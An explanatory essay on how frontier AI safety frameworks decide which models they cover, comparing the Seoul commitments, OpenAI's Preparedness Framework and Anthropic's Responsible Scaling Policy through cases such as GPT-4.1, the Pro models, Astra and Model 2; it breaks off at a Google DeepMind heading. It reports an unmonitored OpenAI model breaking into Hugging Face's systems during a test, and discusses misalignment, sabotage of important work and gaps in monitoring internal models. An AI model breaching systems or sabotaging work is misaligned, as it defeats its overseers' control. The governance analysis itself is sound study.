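# Which Models a Developer's AI Safety Framework Applies To

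## What an applicability clause decides

An AI safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out how it will look for severe, large-scale risks from its most capable models, and what it will do when it finds one. Such risks include help with making biological weapons and automated attacks on critical computer systems. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI followed within months with its Preparedness Framework. By December 2025 twelve developers had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous abilities in AI models. All twelve frameworks describe safeguards for models released to users. Nine set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards, and eight give conditions for halting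 a model's development.

Researchers have mostly asked how good these promises are. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The best framework earned 34 percent and the median was 18 percent. Many commitments were so vague that an outsider could hardly tell whether the company had kept them. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026), the Future of Life Institute credited five leading developers with fuller frameworks but judged that they still had "weak teeth".

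A framework's applicability clause is the wording that determines which models its promises cover, and when. Frameworks need this wording because they concern frontier models, roughly the most capable general-purpose models of their day, and a large developer also builds many other models. The clause may be a sentence near the front, part of a definition, or spread across several passages.

### A chain of conditions

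Safety frameworks set out what a developer will do if a model meets certain conditions. *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large developers, describes two thresholds, applied in sequence. A model reaches the first, an "enabling capability threshold", when it has an ability that could lead to extreme harm without further safeguards. The developer then adds safeguards and applies the second threshold, which is whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the model or continue training it. If the risk is too high, the developer holds the model back.

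That account begins with a model already under test. With coverage put in front, a promise to halt depends on four things happening in order:

1. The framework covers the model.
2. The developer tests the model for dangerous abilities.
3. The tests show an ability above the threshold.
4. The safeguards turn out to be inadequate.

A hypothetical company, Alder, sets a strict threshold by committing not to release any frontier model that gives a novice useful help toward a biological weapon. It defines a frontier model as one that scores higher than every model on the market in a standard set of general ability tests. Alder then builds a model that scores 84 when the best model on the market scores 86. The new model is not a frontier model under this definition, so Alder does no biological testing and releases it for anyone to download. Even if the model would have given a novice useful help,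 Alder has kept its commitment. A threshold twice as strict would have made no difference, but changing "higher than every model" to "within five points of the best" would have required Alder to test the model.

Alder might test the model anyway, out of caution. But then the public would be relying on Alder's judgment at the time, and a published framework was supposed to give people a firmer assurance.

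There is a decent case for clauses like Alder's. Testing for dangerous abilities takes time and specialist labor, and a model weaker than those already on the market may add little danger. The Frontier Model Forum reasons similarly when it describes frameworks as most valuable where a model creates "heightened marginal risk", rather than being one more tool about as useful as existing ones. But the argument holds only if the existing model is just as easy to misuse. In the example, the model that scores 86 might run on its maker's servers behind filters and account bans, while anyone can download Alder's and strip out its safeguards. The argument also depends on dangerous abilities rising with general ability, and a model two points behind overall could well be ahead in biology.

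### Four questions

*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the research group LawAI, points out that nobody can enforce or comply with a law about a category of product without some way to tell which products it covers. The same applies to a framework, which has to answer four questions to make its coverage clear. If a developer leaves one of them open, it has in effect reserved the right to decide the answer itself when the question comes up.

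The LawAI paper sorts the possible tests for a frontier model by what they measure. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, is easy to count, and developers can estimate it before training starts. This helps explain why several laws now use it to determine which models they cover. But compute is only a proxy for ability, which is itself only a proxy for risk. A test of ability is more closely tied to risk, but it is hard to carry out and generally impossible until the model exists. Risk itself is even harder to measure. A developer can also use the term "frontier model" without defining it.

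Many definitions compare the new model with a baseline, and the choice of baseline can matter more than the rest of the clause. An own-best baseline is the developer's own earlier models, while an industry baseline is the most capable models from any developer. The two are nearly equivalent for a company at the head of the field, but not for one in fifth place. Each of that company's new flagships beats its predecessor and so counts under an own-best baseline, but under an industry baseline the company can release models for years without any of them counting. The choice of earlier model also matters. If a company compares each model with the one just before it, instead of with the last one it tested in full, its models can become much more capable over several releases without any single increase being large enough to count.

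An applicability clause also decides the trigger, the event that makes an assessment due. A developer trains a model, often uses it inside the company (internal deployment), releases it to people outside (external deployment) and later updates it. If only release is a trigger, the developer does not have to assess the model in the months before, when its own staff may already be using it heavily. METR points out that merely possessing a dangerous model carries risk if thieves can steal its weights, the file of numbers that training produces and that contains the model's abilities. If only the *first* release is a trigger, later changes require no assessment. METR also notes that added tools and better prompting can raise a model's abilities substantially after the main training run. Fine-tuning, a further and usually shorter round of training on selected data, can do the same.

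An applicability clause also decides whose models count. Derivative models are harder to classify than the developer's own flagship. They are made from an existing model, either by fine-tuning it or by distillation, which means training a new model, usually a smaller one, on a stronger model's outputs. Maldonado observes in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that such methods can yield small models that have much of a large model's behavior at a fraction of its cost. A clause based only on the compute used in the last round of training could miss them. Outsiders also make derivatives, particularly when a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download (open weights). After Meta released its Llama 2 models this way in July 2023, an uncensored version of one of them appeared online within a day, according to Scharre, Depp and Fist (2023) in *Biden-Harris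 Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. Some technology companies also host models that other firms have trained and sell access to them through a cloud service. A framework can cover those models or leave them to their makers.

### The Seoul definition

Many of the frameworks are meant to fulfil a promise that developers made together. On 21 May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), names sixteen signatories. Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology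 Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI had joined by 7 February 2025.

Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. According to the full text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies also agreed to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, to check whether their models have crossed them, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep the risk below those thresholds. The commitments are voluntary, and the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. Twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework by the end of 2025, according to the list in METR's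 *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. IBM had summarized its existing practices, Samsung had a framework for AI that runs on devices, and the other six, including Mistral and Zhipu, had not yet published one.

The applicability clause comes at the end of the commitments. The signatories define frontier AI as highly capable, general-purpose models or systems that can handle many kinds of task and "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". The next sentence limits the whole document, whose references to AI models or systems "pertain to frontier AI models or systems only". A signatory whose models never match the most advanced ones has therefore promised very little about them in this document.

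Earlier definitions were narrower. In July 2023 seven American companies made safety commitments to the White House, and where these mentioned particular models, they covered only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023) lists GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the models a new one had to surpass. Fist pointed out in the commentary by Scharre and colleagues that this left out any new model merely as capable as GPT-4. The Frontier Model Forum, which started the same month, used a similar definition, given in Google's *Frontier Model Forum* as models that "exceed" the most advanced existing ones. That November, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) introduced "match or exceed". The Seoul signatories kept that wording, so a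 developer whose models only match the leading ones is covered. They dropped Bletchley's inclusion of some narrow AI systems with harmful abilities and its phrase "today's most advanced models".

Without "today's", the Seoul text leaves the date of the comparison open. If new models are compared with the best models of May 2024, when the first companies signed, the threshold stays fixed as the field advances, and before long nearly every new flagship model meets it. If they are compared with the best models of the moment, the threshold rises with the field and only the leading models meet it. The second reading is probably more natural, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) likewise treats the frontier as a boundary that shifts with technical progress. But a model can match the leading models when its training ends and trail them by its release, and the Seoul text doesn't specify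 which date counts. The signatories also committed to assessing risks before and during training "as appropriate". At that stage, a developer can only forecast whether its model will match the leading ones.

It is no clearer which models are the "most advanced." Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, listed seven frontier models in May 2026, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek. Many other models might count as frontier AI if the standard is the weakest of the seven, while most of the seven might not count if it is the strongest. Sexton also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were giving only select organizations access to their latest models, which were unusually good at cyber offense and defense. It is unclear whether a model that most people cannot use belongs in the comparison.

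The signatories also did not choose a measure for deciding whether a model matches the leaders. Matching could mean a similar average score across many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), a similar score on each of them, or similar strength in the dangerous subjects alone. The companies agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, but they did not ask for the same when deciding whether a model is covered, and they named nobody to settle disputes about coverage.

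### Three kinds of clause

That left each developer to write its own clause, and these clauses fall into three broad kinds. Some cover every new frontier model, which includes many models if the developer defines the term broadly but is unclear if it offers no definition. Others cover only models that beat a baseline, so a model's coverage can depend on who built it or what a rival recently released. Still others cover particular releases, such as a named model or models that the developer offers to the public in a certain way. Outsiders can easily check whether a named model is covered, but the next model isn't covered until someone edits the document. A developer can also combine these approaches, for instance by covering every new frontier model at its first release and later versions only if they are markedly more capable.

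## How OpenAI lists the systems it covers

OpenAI combines several of these approaches. Section 3.2, "Testing scope", of its *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025) sets a general test for which systems the framework covers. It then gives four examples, which range from new flagship models to agents that only OpenAI's staff use.

The April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework still appears to be in force. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). But OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two weeks later, still linked to the April 2025 version, and OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists no replacement in its posts from 7 October to 9 November. OpenAI also published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to explain how it meets new laws, but OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness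 Framework was still "the foundation" of its approach.

### A general test and four examples

The general test covers a deployment, whether new or updated, if there is a "plausible chance" that the system will cross one of OpenAI's capability thresholds and no existing Safeguards Report deals with the risks involved. A Safeguards Report is an internal document in which OpenAI describes the protections for a deployment and the evidence that they work. The thresholds concern biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research.

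Somebody at OpenAI has to judge what is plausible before the framework's tests begin, because only systems that qualify need testing. The condition about existing reports could also narrow the clause as models improve. Once OpenAI has a Safeguards Report for a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon, the clause may not cover a later model with the same ability. OpenAI expects to reuse safeguards across deployments and writes that most deployments may need few new ones.

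The four items that follow are only "examples" of covered deployments, so a system can meet the test without appearing on the list. It is less clear whether a system on the list can fail the test. Suppose OpenAI builds a frontier model that it believes has no plausible chance of reaching a threshold. The framework covers that model if "every frontier model" is a rule, but may not if the phrase only illustrates the general test. The word "every" favors reading the phrase as a rule. So does OpenAI's announcement of version 2, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), in which the company promised to publish its findings "with each frontier model release".

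The first item on the list is frontier models that OpenAI plans to deploy externally, such as its reasoning models o1 and o3. Because coverage depends on a plan to deploy, OpenAI has to test these models before outsiders have access. This would be the firmest promise in the clause if it were clear which models counted as frontier models, but OpenAI does not define the term anywhere in the framework. It doesn't specify a measure of ability, or whether the baseline is its own best model or the industry's.

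The next item is agentic systems, which carry out long tasks with software tools and little supervision. These qualify if they represent "a substantial increase in the capability frontier". This is the only item that mentions systems OpenAI doesn't release, and of those it includes only "significant agents". OpenAI has to decide whether an internal agent is significant and whether the increase is substantial, and it hasn't specified whose frontier it means. If it compares each agent only with the previous one, a series of modest improvements might never qualify.

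A model already on the market can also come back into scope if OpenAI changes how it deploys the model. The company's examples are allowing customers to fine-tune it, releasing its weights, and adding significant features. Any of these could undermine an earlier assessment, since customers might remove the model's refusals or run copies that OpenAI cannot monitor. The change has to be significant enough that the earlier reports are "no longer reasonably applicable". If OpenAI decided at launch that the framework didn't cover a model, there may be no earlier reports for this condition to apply to, and only the general test could bring the model into scope.

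Incremental updates and distilled models count if they show "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". OpenAI adds in a footnote that derivatives of a model below its High threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures if it made them by distillation, fine-tuning or quantization (compressing a model by storing its weights less precisely). That presumption is sensible for a compressed copy, which will usually be a little weaker than the original, but less reliable for a fine-tuned model, because fine-tuning can add abilities. Routine benchmarks might reveal an unexpected gain in coding, but OpenAI could miss one in virology if it skips the biology tests because it expects no improvement.

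The footnote matters less than it used to, because OpenAI's main models now cross the High threshold. OpenAI treated its flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the two cheaper models in the family, Terra and Luna, as High in both biology and cybersecurity (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026).

The clause has two more provisions. If OpenAI forecasts that a model could pose a severe risk before release, it will choose a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through development, and apply the framework to that. If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group decides. This is a panel of OpenAI leaders appointed by the company's leadership. Leadership can also make decisions without the panel, and the company's board can reverse them. No outsider has a vote on coverage, and OpenAI doesn't promise to publish its rulings.

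### High and Critical

Once the framework covers a model, OpenAI runs automated tests and summarizes the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. The next steps depend on whether the model reaches either of two capability levels.

A model is at the High level if it significantly increases the risk from existing routes to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In biology, a model is High if it gives a novice meaningful help to create a known threat. Before deploying a High model, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It must also have security controls while the model is in development. If the model is High in cybersecurity, OpenAI also needs safeguards against misalignment (the model acting against its developers' intentions) before large-scale internal use.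 OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without such safeguards.

The Critical level covers abilities that create a new kind of route to severe harm. In cybersecurity, one such ability is finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. If a model reaches this level, OpenAI needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Until it has specified adequate safeguards, it must "halt further development".

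*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, says OpenAI pays much more attention to misalignment during internal deployment, but criticizes the passages on safeguards for setting no level of assurance. The phrase "sufficiently minimize" does leave a lot open. The framework's coverage also has a gap, because OpenAI wrote its testing scope mainly around deployments, while the Critical duties concern development. For a model OpenAI doesn't plan to release, the relevant parts of the testing scope are the general test, the item on internal agents and the provision on checkpoints. All three depend on OpenAI's estimate of what the model can do.

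In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical-level ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI released the model two days later.

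This was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety concerns, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks, continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and held back a large training run until 28 August. Whether this satisfied the framework depends on when the duty to halt began. If it began on 7 August, when OpenAI could no longer rule out Critical ability, the company did less than it had promised. If it began only with the formal finding on 1 September, OpenAI already had safeguards that it considered adequate. OpenAI had also written in version 2 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but Astra reached that level before the update.

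OpenAI recognized the danger of Astra before release, but it made a worse forecast about another unreleased model, which broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test that summer. Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what it could do. OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had focused on internal deployments of frontier models and on frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work.

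The scope of monitoring is separate from section 3.2, and the breach doesn't show that OpenAI misapplied the clause. But the clause relies on the same sort of forecast for internal systems, and the forecast in this case was badly wrong.

### GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5

The best-known dispute over coverage began the day before version 2 came out. On 14 April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, the safety report that usually accompanies its models. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that there would be no separate card because GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model" (*OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025). A month later, when OpenAI brought GPT-4.1 to paying ChatGPT users, TechCrunch (2025) reported that researchers had responded to the original release by saying the company was lowering its transparency standards. Briefly's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT* reports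 that OpenAI's head of safety systems had by then described the safety considerations for GPT-4.1 as substantial but different from those for frontier models.

OpenAI's position is defensible if "frontier" means the company's most capable models at the time. The framework gives o1 and o3 as examples, and OpenAI promoted GPT-4.1 as a faster alternative to the o-series.

But OpenAI also promoted GPT-4.1 as a clear advance on GPT-4o. Its *GPT-4.1* announcement reported that paid graders preferred the new model's websites to GPT-4o's 80 percent of the time. OpenAI had included GPT-4o in a list of frontier model releases for which it had published safety findings, so it counted GPT-4o as a frontier release but not a later model that beat it at coding. These decisions are consistent only if the baseline had changed in the meantime. The same list includes o3-mini, a small model, which suggests that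 a model doesn't have to be the company's largest to count. An outsider could guess at OpenAI's rule from these cases but couldn't have predicted from the framework whether GPT-4.1 would count.

Despite the missing card, OpenAI may have tested GPT-4.1 for dangerous abilities and not published the results. Section 3.2 governs testing, while OpenAI's promise to publish results is in a different section and applies to "major deployments", another term it leaves undefined. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT* later reported that GPT-4.1 scored 0.96 on jailbreak prompts written by people (attempts to talk a model out of its refusals) but only 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic jailbreak test, behind GPT-4o-mini and o3. Those tests measure how well a model resists misuse, but the framework's thresholds concern how much help it would give someone who got past the refusals.

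OpenAI's use of the word "frontier" for GPT-4.5 is also hard to follow. In February 2025, the company reportedly said in its launch documents that GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model, then removed the statement. There is firmer evidence that in April it included GPT-4.5 in the same list of frontier model releases. The label made less practical difference for GPT-4.5, since OpenAI published its findings on the model anyway, than for GPT-4.1, where it was the company's whole reason for not publishing a card.

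### The Pro models

A similar dispute arose in 2026 over GPT-5.4 Pro, one of OpenAI's most capable models. OpenAI released it on 5 March alongside GPT-5.4 Thinking, and published a system card for Thinking (*GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*, 2026) but none for Pro. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Pro was probably the best model in the world for many tasks that bear on catastrophic risk, including biological research and cyberattacks. The post says that, to the best of its authors' knowledge, OpenAI released Pro without any safety evaluations. A later addition to the post says that OpenAI's Pro models had lacked system cards since at least o3-pro.

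OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) explains why the company handles Pro models this way. GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, with a setting that uses extra computing power to make several attempts at a question in parallel. OpenAI therefore generally treats the results for GPT-5.5 as "strong proxies" for Pro.

That argument is reasonable about the model's behavior, such as which requests it refuses. It is weaker about ability, because customers use Pro to get better answers than the ordinary setting gives. OpenAI's own framework also gives a reason to doubt the argument. In the section just before the testing scope, the company writes that its evaluations should approximate everything an attacker could extract from a model, including by using "the highest-capability tier of system settings". If Pro is that tier, results from a lower tier could understate the danger.

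OpenAI can partly defend itself by citing the condition about existing Safeguards Reports. The safeguards it already had for High cyber ability in GPT-5.4 Thinking may have addressed the same risks in Pro. But OpenAI still needed to know whether the extra computing brought Pro close to the Critical level, and it could not tell from the Thinking results alone. OpenAI seems to have accepted some of this criticism by April, since it evaluated GPT-5.5 Pro separately "in certain cases" where it judged the setting could materially affect the risks.

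The difficulty here was more with the word "model" than with "frontier". The first item on the list plainly covers Pro if it is a separate frontier model, but if it is a setting, OpenAI can treat the earlier assessment as enough. The general test avoids this problem because it refers to deployments, and Pro was surely a new deployment, but coverage then depends again on what the company finds plausible.

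### An undefined word in a detailed list

The list is better than a single sentence about new frontier models, which would omit internal agents and changes to models already on the market. The items are examples, so OpenAI can't exclude a dangerous product just because it isn't listed.

The list's weakness is that OpenAI decides which models are frontier models. Readers can tell from words such as "substantial" and "unexpectedly" that OpenAI will have to use its judgment, but "every frontier model" sounds like a rule without exceptions. A spokesperson's one-sentence answer was enough to exclude GPT-4.1, a widely used model, from that category. The other entries don't fill this gap, because a new model that OpenAI considers ordinary is not an agent, a changed deployment or a surprising update, so only the general test could still cover it.

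OpenAI has recently reported on its models more broadly than it did in 2025. It added appendices to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for two later models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and for "dots", a line of always-on agents that run on Astra. In October it published an addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra. A model like GPT-4.1 would probably get at least an appendix today, but OpenAI could stop this practice without amending section 3.2.

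OpenAI set a clearer threshold after the Hugging Face breach, when it required its new monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for models "of Sol capability or higher". OpenAI would still have to choose a measure of capability, but Sol is a named model that people outside the company have used, so they could compare a new model with it and dispute OpenAI's answer. The threshold also would not change when a stronger model comes out.

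## How Anthropic and Google DeepMind decide which new models to assess

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both use the own-best baseline, comparing new models with their own earlier ones. Both also used to set numerical thresholds for the comparison. Anthropic's more detailed rule required a full assessment when a model was at least four times ahead of the last one assessed in effective compute, or when six months of smaller improvements had built up. Both companies have since dropped the numbers, and Anthropic now relies mainly on a regular report about all its public models.

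### Anthropic's fourfold test

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) contains the last form of the numerical rule, which was in force until February 2026. Anthropic began with a preliminary assessment of each new model, and of existing models as needed. The purpose was to find out whether the model was "notably more capable" than the last one that had undergone a comprehensive assessment. A model met that description if at least one of these was true:

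- Its results on automated tests in risk-relevant subjects had improved by the equivalent of a fourfold or greater rise in effective compute.
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out a model's abilities had accumulated.

The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, could also call for a comprehensive assessment at any time. Otherwise, for a model below the standard, "no further testing is necessary".

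In a comprehensive assessment, Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach any of its capability thresholds, even if an attacker stole it or fine-tuned it. The company tested versions without the safety training that might hide dangerous abilities. If Anthropic couldn't show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed that threshold and strengthen its safeguards. It aimed to finish the assessment within about a month of a model becoming notably more capable.

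The first version of Anthropic's policy set an interval of three months, which the company extended to six in October 2024. It explained that the shorter interval had pushed its teams to test often when they should have been improving their tests. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges, on its page of policy updates, that its last evaluations under the old interval finished three days late. The breach was trivial, but Anthropic could report it only because its rule set a deadline, which OpenAI's "plausible chance" criterion does not.

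### What effective compute measures

Developers improve their models by using more training compute and by finding better training methods, which produce a stronger model from the same number of operations. Effective compute accounts for both. If a new model has K times the effective compute of an older one, it performs as well on the relevant tasks as the older model would have if trained with K times as much compute.

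Suppose a developer's last assessed model scores 60 on a set of biology and coding tests, and the developer knows from smaller training runs that every doubling of compute adds five points. A fourfold increase in effective compute, which triggers a comprehensive assessment, is two doublings, so a new model needs the assessment once it scores 70. A score of 69 is a gain of 1.8 doublings, or about 3.5 times the effective compute, which is below the trigger, while a score of 71 is a gain of 2.2 doublings, or about 4.6 times, which is above it. The developer might have trained the model that scores 71 with only 2.3 times as much actual compute, if better methods made each operation twice as productive.

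The result is sensitive to the developer's estimate of how many points a doubling adds. If it were six points instead of five, the model that scored 71 would come out at about 3.6 and would not trigger the assessment. Anthropic called the measurement an open research question and reserved the right to replace the metric. It planned to use a weighted combination of several datasets, so small gains in other subjects could hide a large gain in a dangerous one. The company also defined effective compute for pretrained models, which have finished the first stage of training but not the fine-tuning that follows. It had no good measure of what the later work added and counted that work in months instead.

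### Many small steps

A baseline set by the developer's own best earlier model rises as the developer's models improve, regardless of what its rivals release. It is also practical, because the developer still has its old models and can give them the same tests as the new one.

But small increases can compound into a large one. If a developer releases four models in a row, each with three times the effective compute of the one before, the fourth has 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 times the effective compute of the starting model, though no single step was fourfold. The table shows which of the four need an assessment under each choice of baseline.

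| Release | Effective compute, compared with the starting model | Assessment due if the baseline is the previous release | Assessment due if the baseline is the last assessed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3× | No (3×) | No (3×) |
| 2 | 9× | No (3×) | Yes (9×) |
| 3 | 27× | No (3×) | No (3×) |
| 4 | 81× | No (3×) | Yes (9×) |

Anthropic compared each new model with the last one it had assessed, so small increases added up. Under that rule, a developer can release a model that falls just short of a fourfold increase without a full assessment, but it can't do so twice in a row.

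The calendar test matters when progress is slower, or when the developer has measured it badly. If a developer releases a model every two months and each has 1.3 times the effective compute of the last, the fifth release has about 3.7 times the effective compute of the last assessed model. The total passes fourfold only at the sixth release, a year after the last assessment. A six-month limit makes an assessment due at the third release, when the total is about 2.2 times. The disadvantage is that a developer sometimes has to repeat expensive tests on a model that has hardly changed, as Anthropic's experience with the three-month interval suggests.

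### Claude Opus 4.1

In August 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1, an update to a model it had fully assessed in May. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) states that the new model met neither part of the test, so the policy required no new evaluations. Fewer than six months had passed, but the addendum gives no figure for the increase in effective compute, so readers have to rely on the company's statement that it was less than fourfold.

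Anthropic tested Opus 4.1 anyway, though less thoroughly than Opus 4. It used only automated tests and skipped trials that measure how much a model helps human participants, attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous behavior, one of its two suites of AI research tasks, and its survey of employees who use the model. It also did not arrange new tests by its government partners before release. Zvi's commentary on the release, *Opus 4.1 Is An Incremental Improvement*, points out that even the tests Anthropic ran were optional.

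The results were consistent with a small update. Opus 4.1 solved 18 of 35 hacking challenges, compared with 16 for Opus 4, and an average of 18.4 of 42 hard programming problems, compared with 16.6. It did slightly better on one long virology task and slightly worse on another. Automated tests can't reveal everything that human trials would, but it would be odd to require months of human trials for a difference this small. The rule seems to have worked about as intended here. Its main defect was that outsiders couldn't check the number it depended on.

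### Anthropic's rule since February 2026

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and removed the fourfold test. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that describes the dangers of its models, the evidence from its evaluations and the safeguards in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and appears to be the current version, sets out which models a report must cover.

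The clause covers every publicly deployed model, however weak or old. Anthropic may analyze similar models together, but it doesn't have to decide whether any of them is a frontier model or an important advance on its predecessor. The clause is unusually broad, and it deals with the small-steps problem by applying regardless of how much each model improves on the last.

Anthropic includes an internal model in a Risk Report only if it determines that the model could pose risks that "significantly exceed" those of models in an earlier report. The relevant risks are high-stakes misalignment, meaning an AI system that sabotages important work, and the automation of research. Anthropic must at least include any internal model that it is deploying for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". The original rule, in version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, covered internal models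 that added significantly to the risks of its public models, including the risk of chemical and biological weapons. By version 3.4, Anthropic had narrowed the list of risks. That makes some sense, since an employee is less likely than a member of the public to be a bioterrorist, but someone could still steal an internal model.

A model released just after one report might not be covered until the next, six months later. Anthropic therefore has to publish a separate analysis when it publicly releases a model that is significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analyzed in public. It also has to publish one when it finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than any model already analyzed. For an internal model, it has 30 days from that finding, not from when employees begin using the model, so a slow decision inside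 the company also delays publication.

Anthropic decides what "significantly" means in each case. It has also changed the baseline for public releases. In version 3.0, the baseline was the set of models in the most recent Risk Report, which stayed fixed until the next report. In version 3.4, it includes any model whose risks Anthropic has analyzed publicly, for instance in a system card. Anthropic usually publishes a system card with a new model, so each release can raise the baseline for the next, and Anthropic might release a series of modestly improved models without having to analyze any of them separately. This could continue for only a few months, until the next Risk Report. Each model would probably also have had some testing, but, as with Opus 4.1, that testing can be much lighter than a full assessment.

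Anthropic's strongest model is also not always available to the public. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic concluded that the model did not advance the frontier beyond Claude Mythos Preview, which the company had offered only to selected organizations. A model can therefore be the most capable one Anthropic has released to the public and still be well below its best. Version 3.4 wouldn't require a separate analysis of such a model, but Anthropic evaluated Opus 4.8 for catastrophic risks anyway.

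Anthropic also promises less than it used to for the models its framework covers. Version 2.2 required specified safeguards before Anthropic could deploy a model that crossed a capability threshold. Under version 3.4, Anthropic mainly has to explain its reasoning, including why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. Its firmer promises to delay development apply only in certain competitive situations, and it handles its legal duties in separate compliance documents. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes the Risk Reports as valuable for transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

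METR reviewed the automated research section of the February 2026 report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also notes that the report's claims applied to Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, not to Mythos Preview. Anthropic produced a separate risk report for Mythos Preview in April, between the two regular reports.

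### Opus 5 and Model 2

Anthropic's next regular report left out Claude Opus 5, a major new model released on 24 July 2026. Anthropic published the report on 14 August, but it covered only the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Version 3.0 had required a report to cover every model that was public at the time of publication, which would have included Opus 5. But on 8 July Anthropic had introduced a "coverage date" of up to 30 days before publication, and 15 July was exactly 30 days before this report came out.

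A coverage date makes sense because a long report takes weeks to write and review, and Anthropic argued that the report could be more thorough without last-minute additions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 still includes evaluations under the policy, and concludes that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, then the company's most capable general-access model. But readers would have to wait for the next Risk Report for a fuller assessment.

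The same report disclosed a model that Anthropic had not released. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) calls it Model 2 and examines it together with Claude Mythos 5 in the chapter on misalignment. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on LessWrong, quotes Anthropic's description of Model 2 as "overall slightly more capable" than Mythos 5, though weaker in some areas. Employees were using both models heavily for coding and other work, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions that it trains but doesn't intend to release.

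If release were the only trigger, Anthropic would never have had to assess Model 2. Even under version 3.4, it may not have had to publish anything about the model before August. A separate analysis is required only if an internal model's risks significantly exceed those of every model already analyzed in public, and a slight lead over Mythos 5 might not be enough. The threshold for the regular report is lower because Anthropic compares internal models with those in earlier Risk Reports, and the February report covered models only up to Opus 4.6.

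### Google DeepMind's rule

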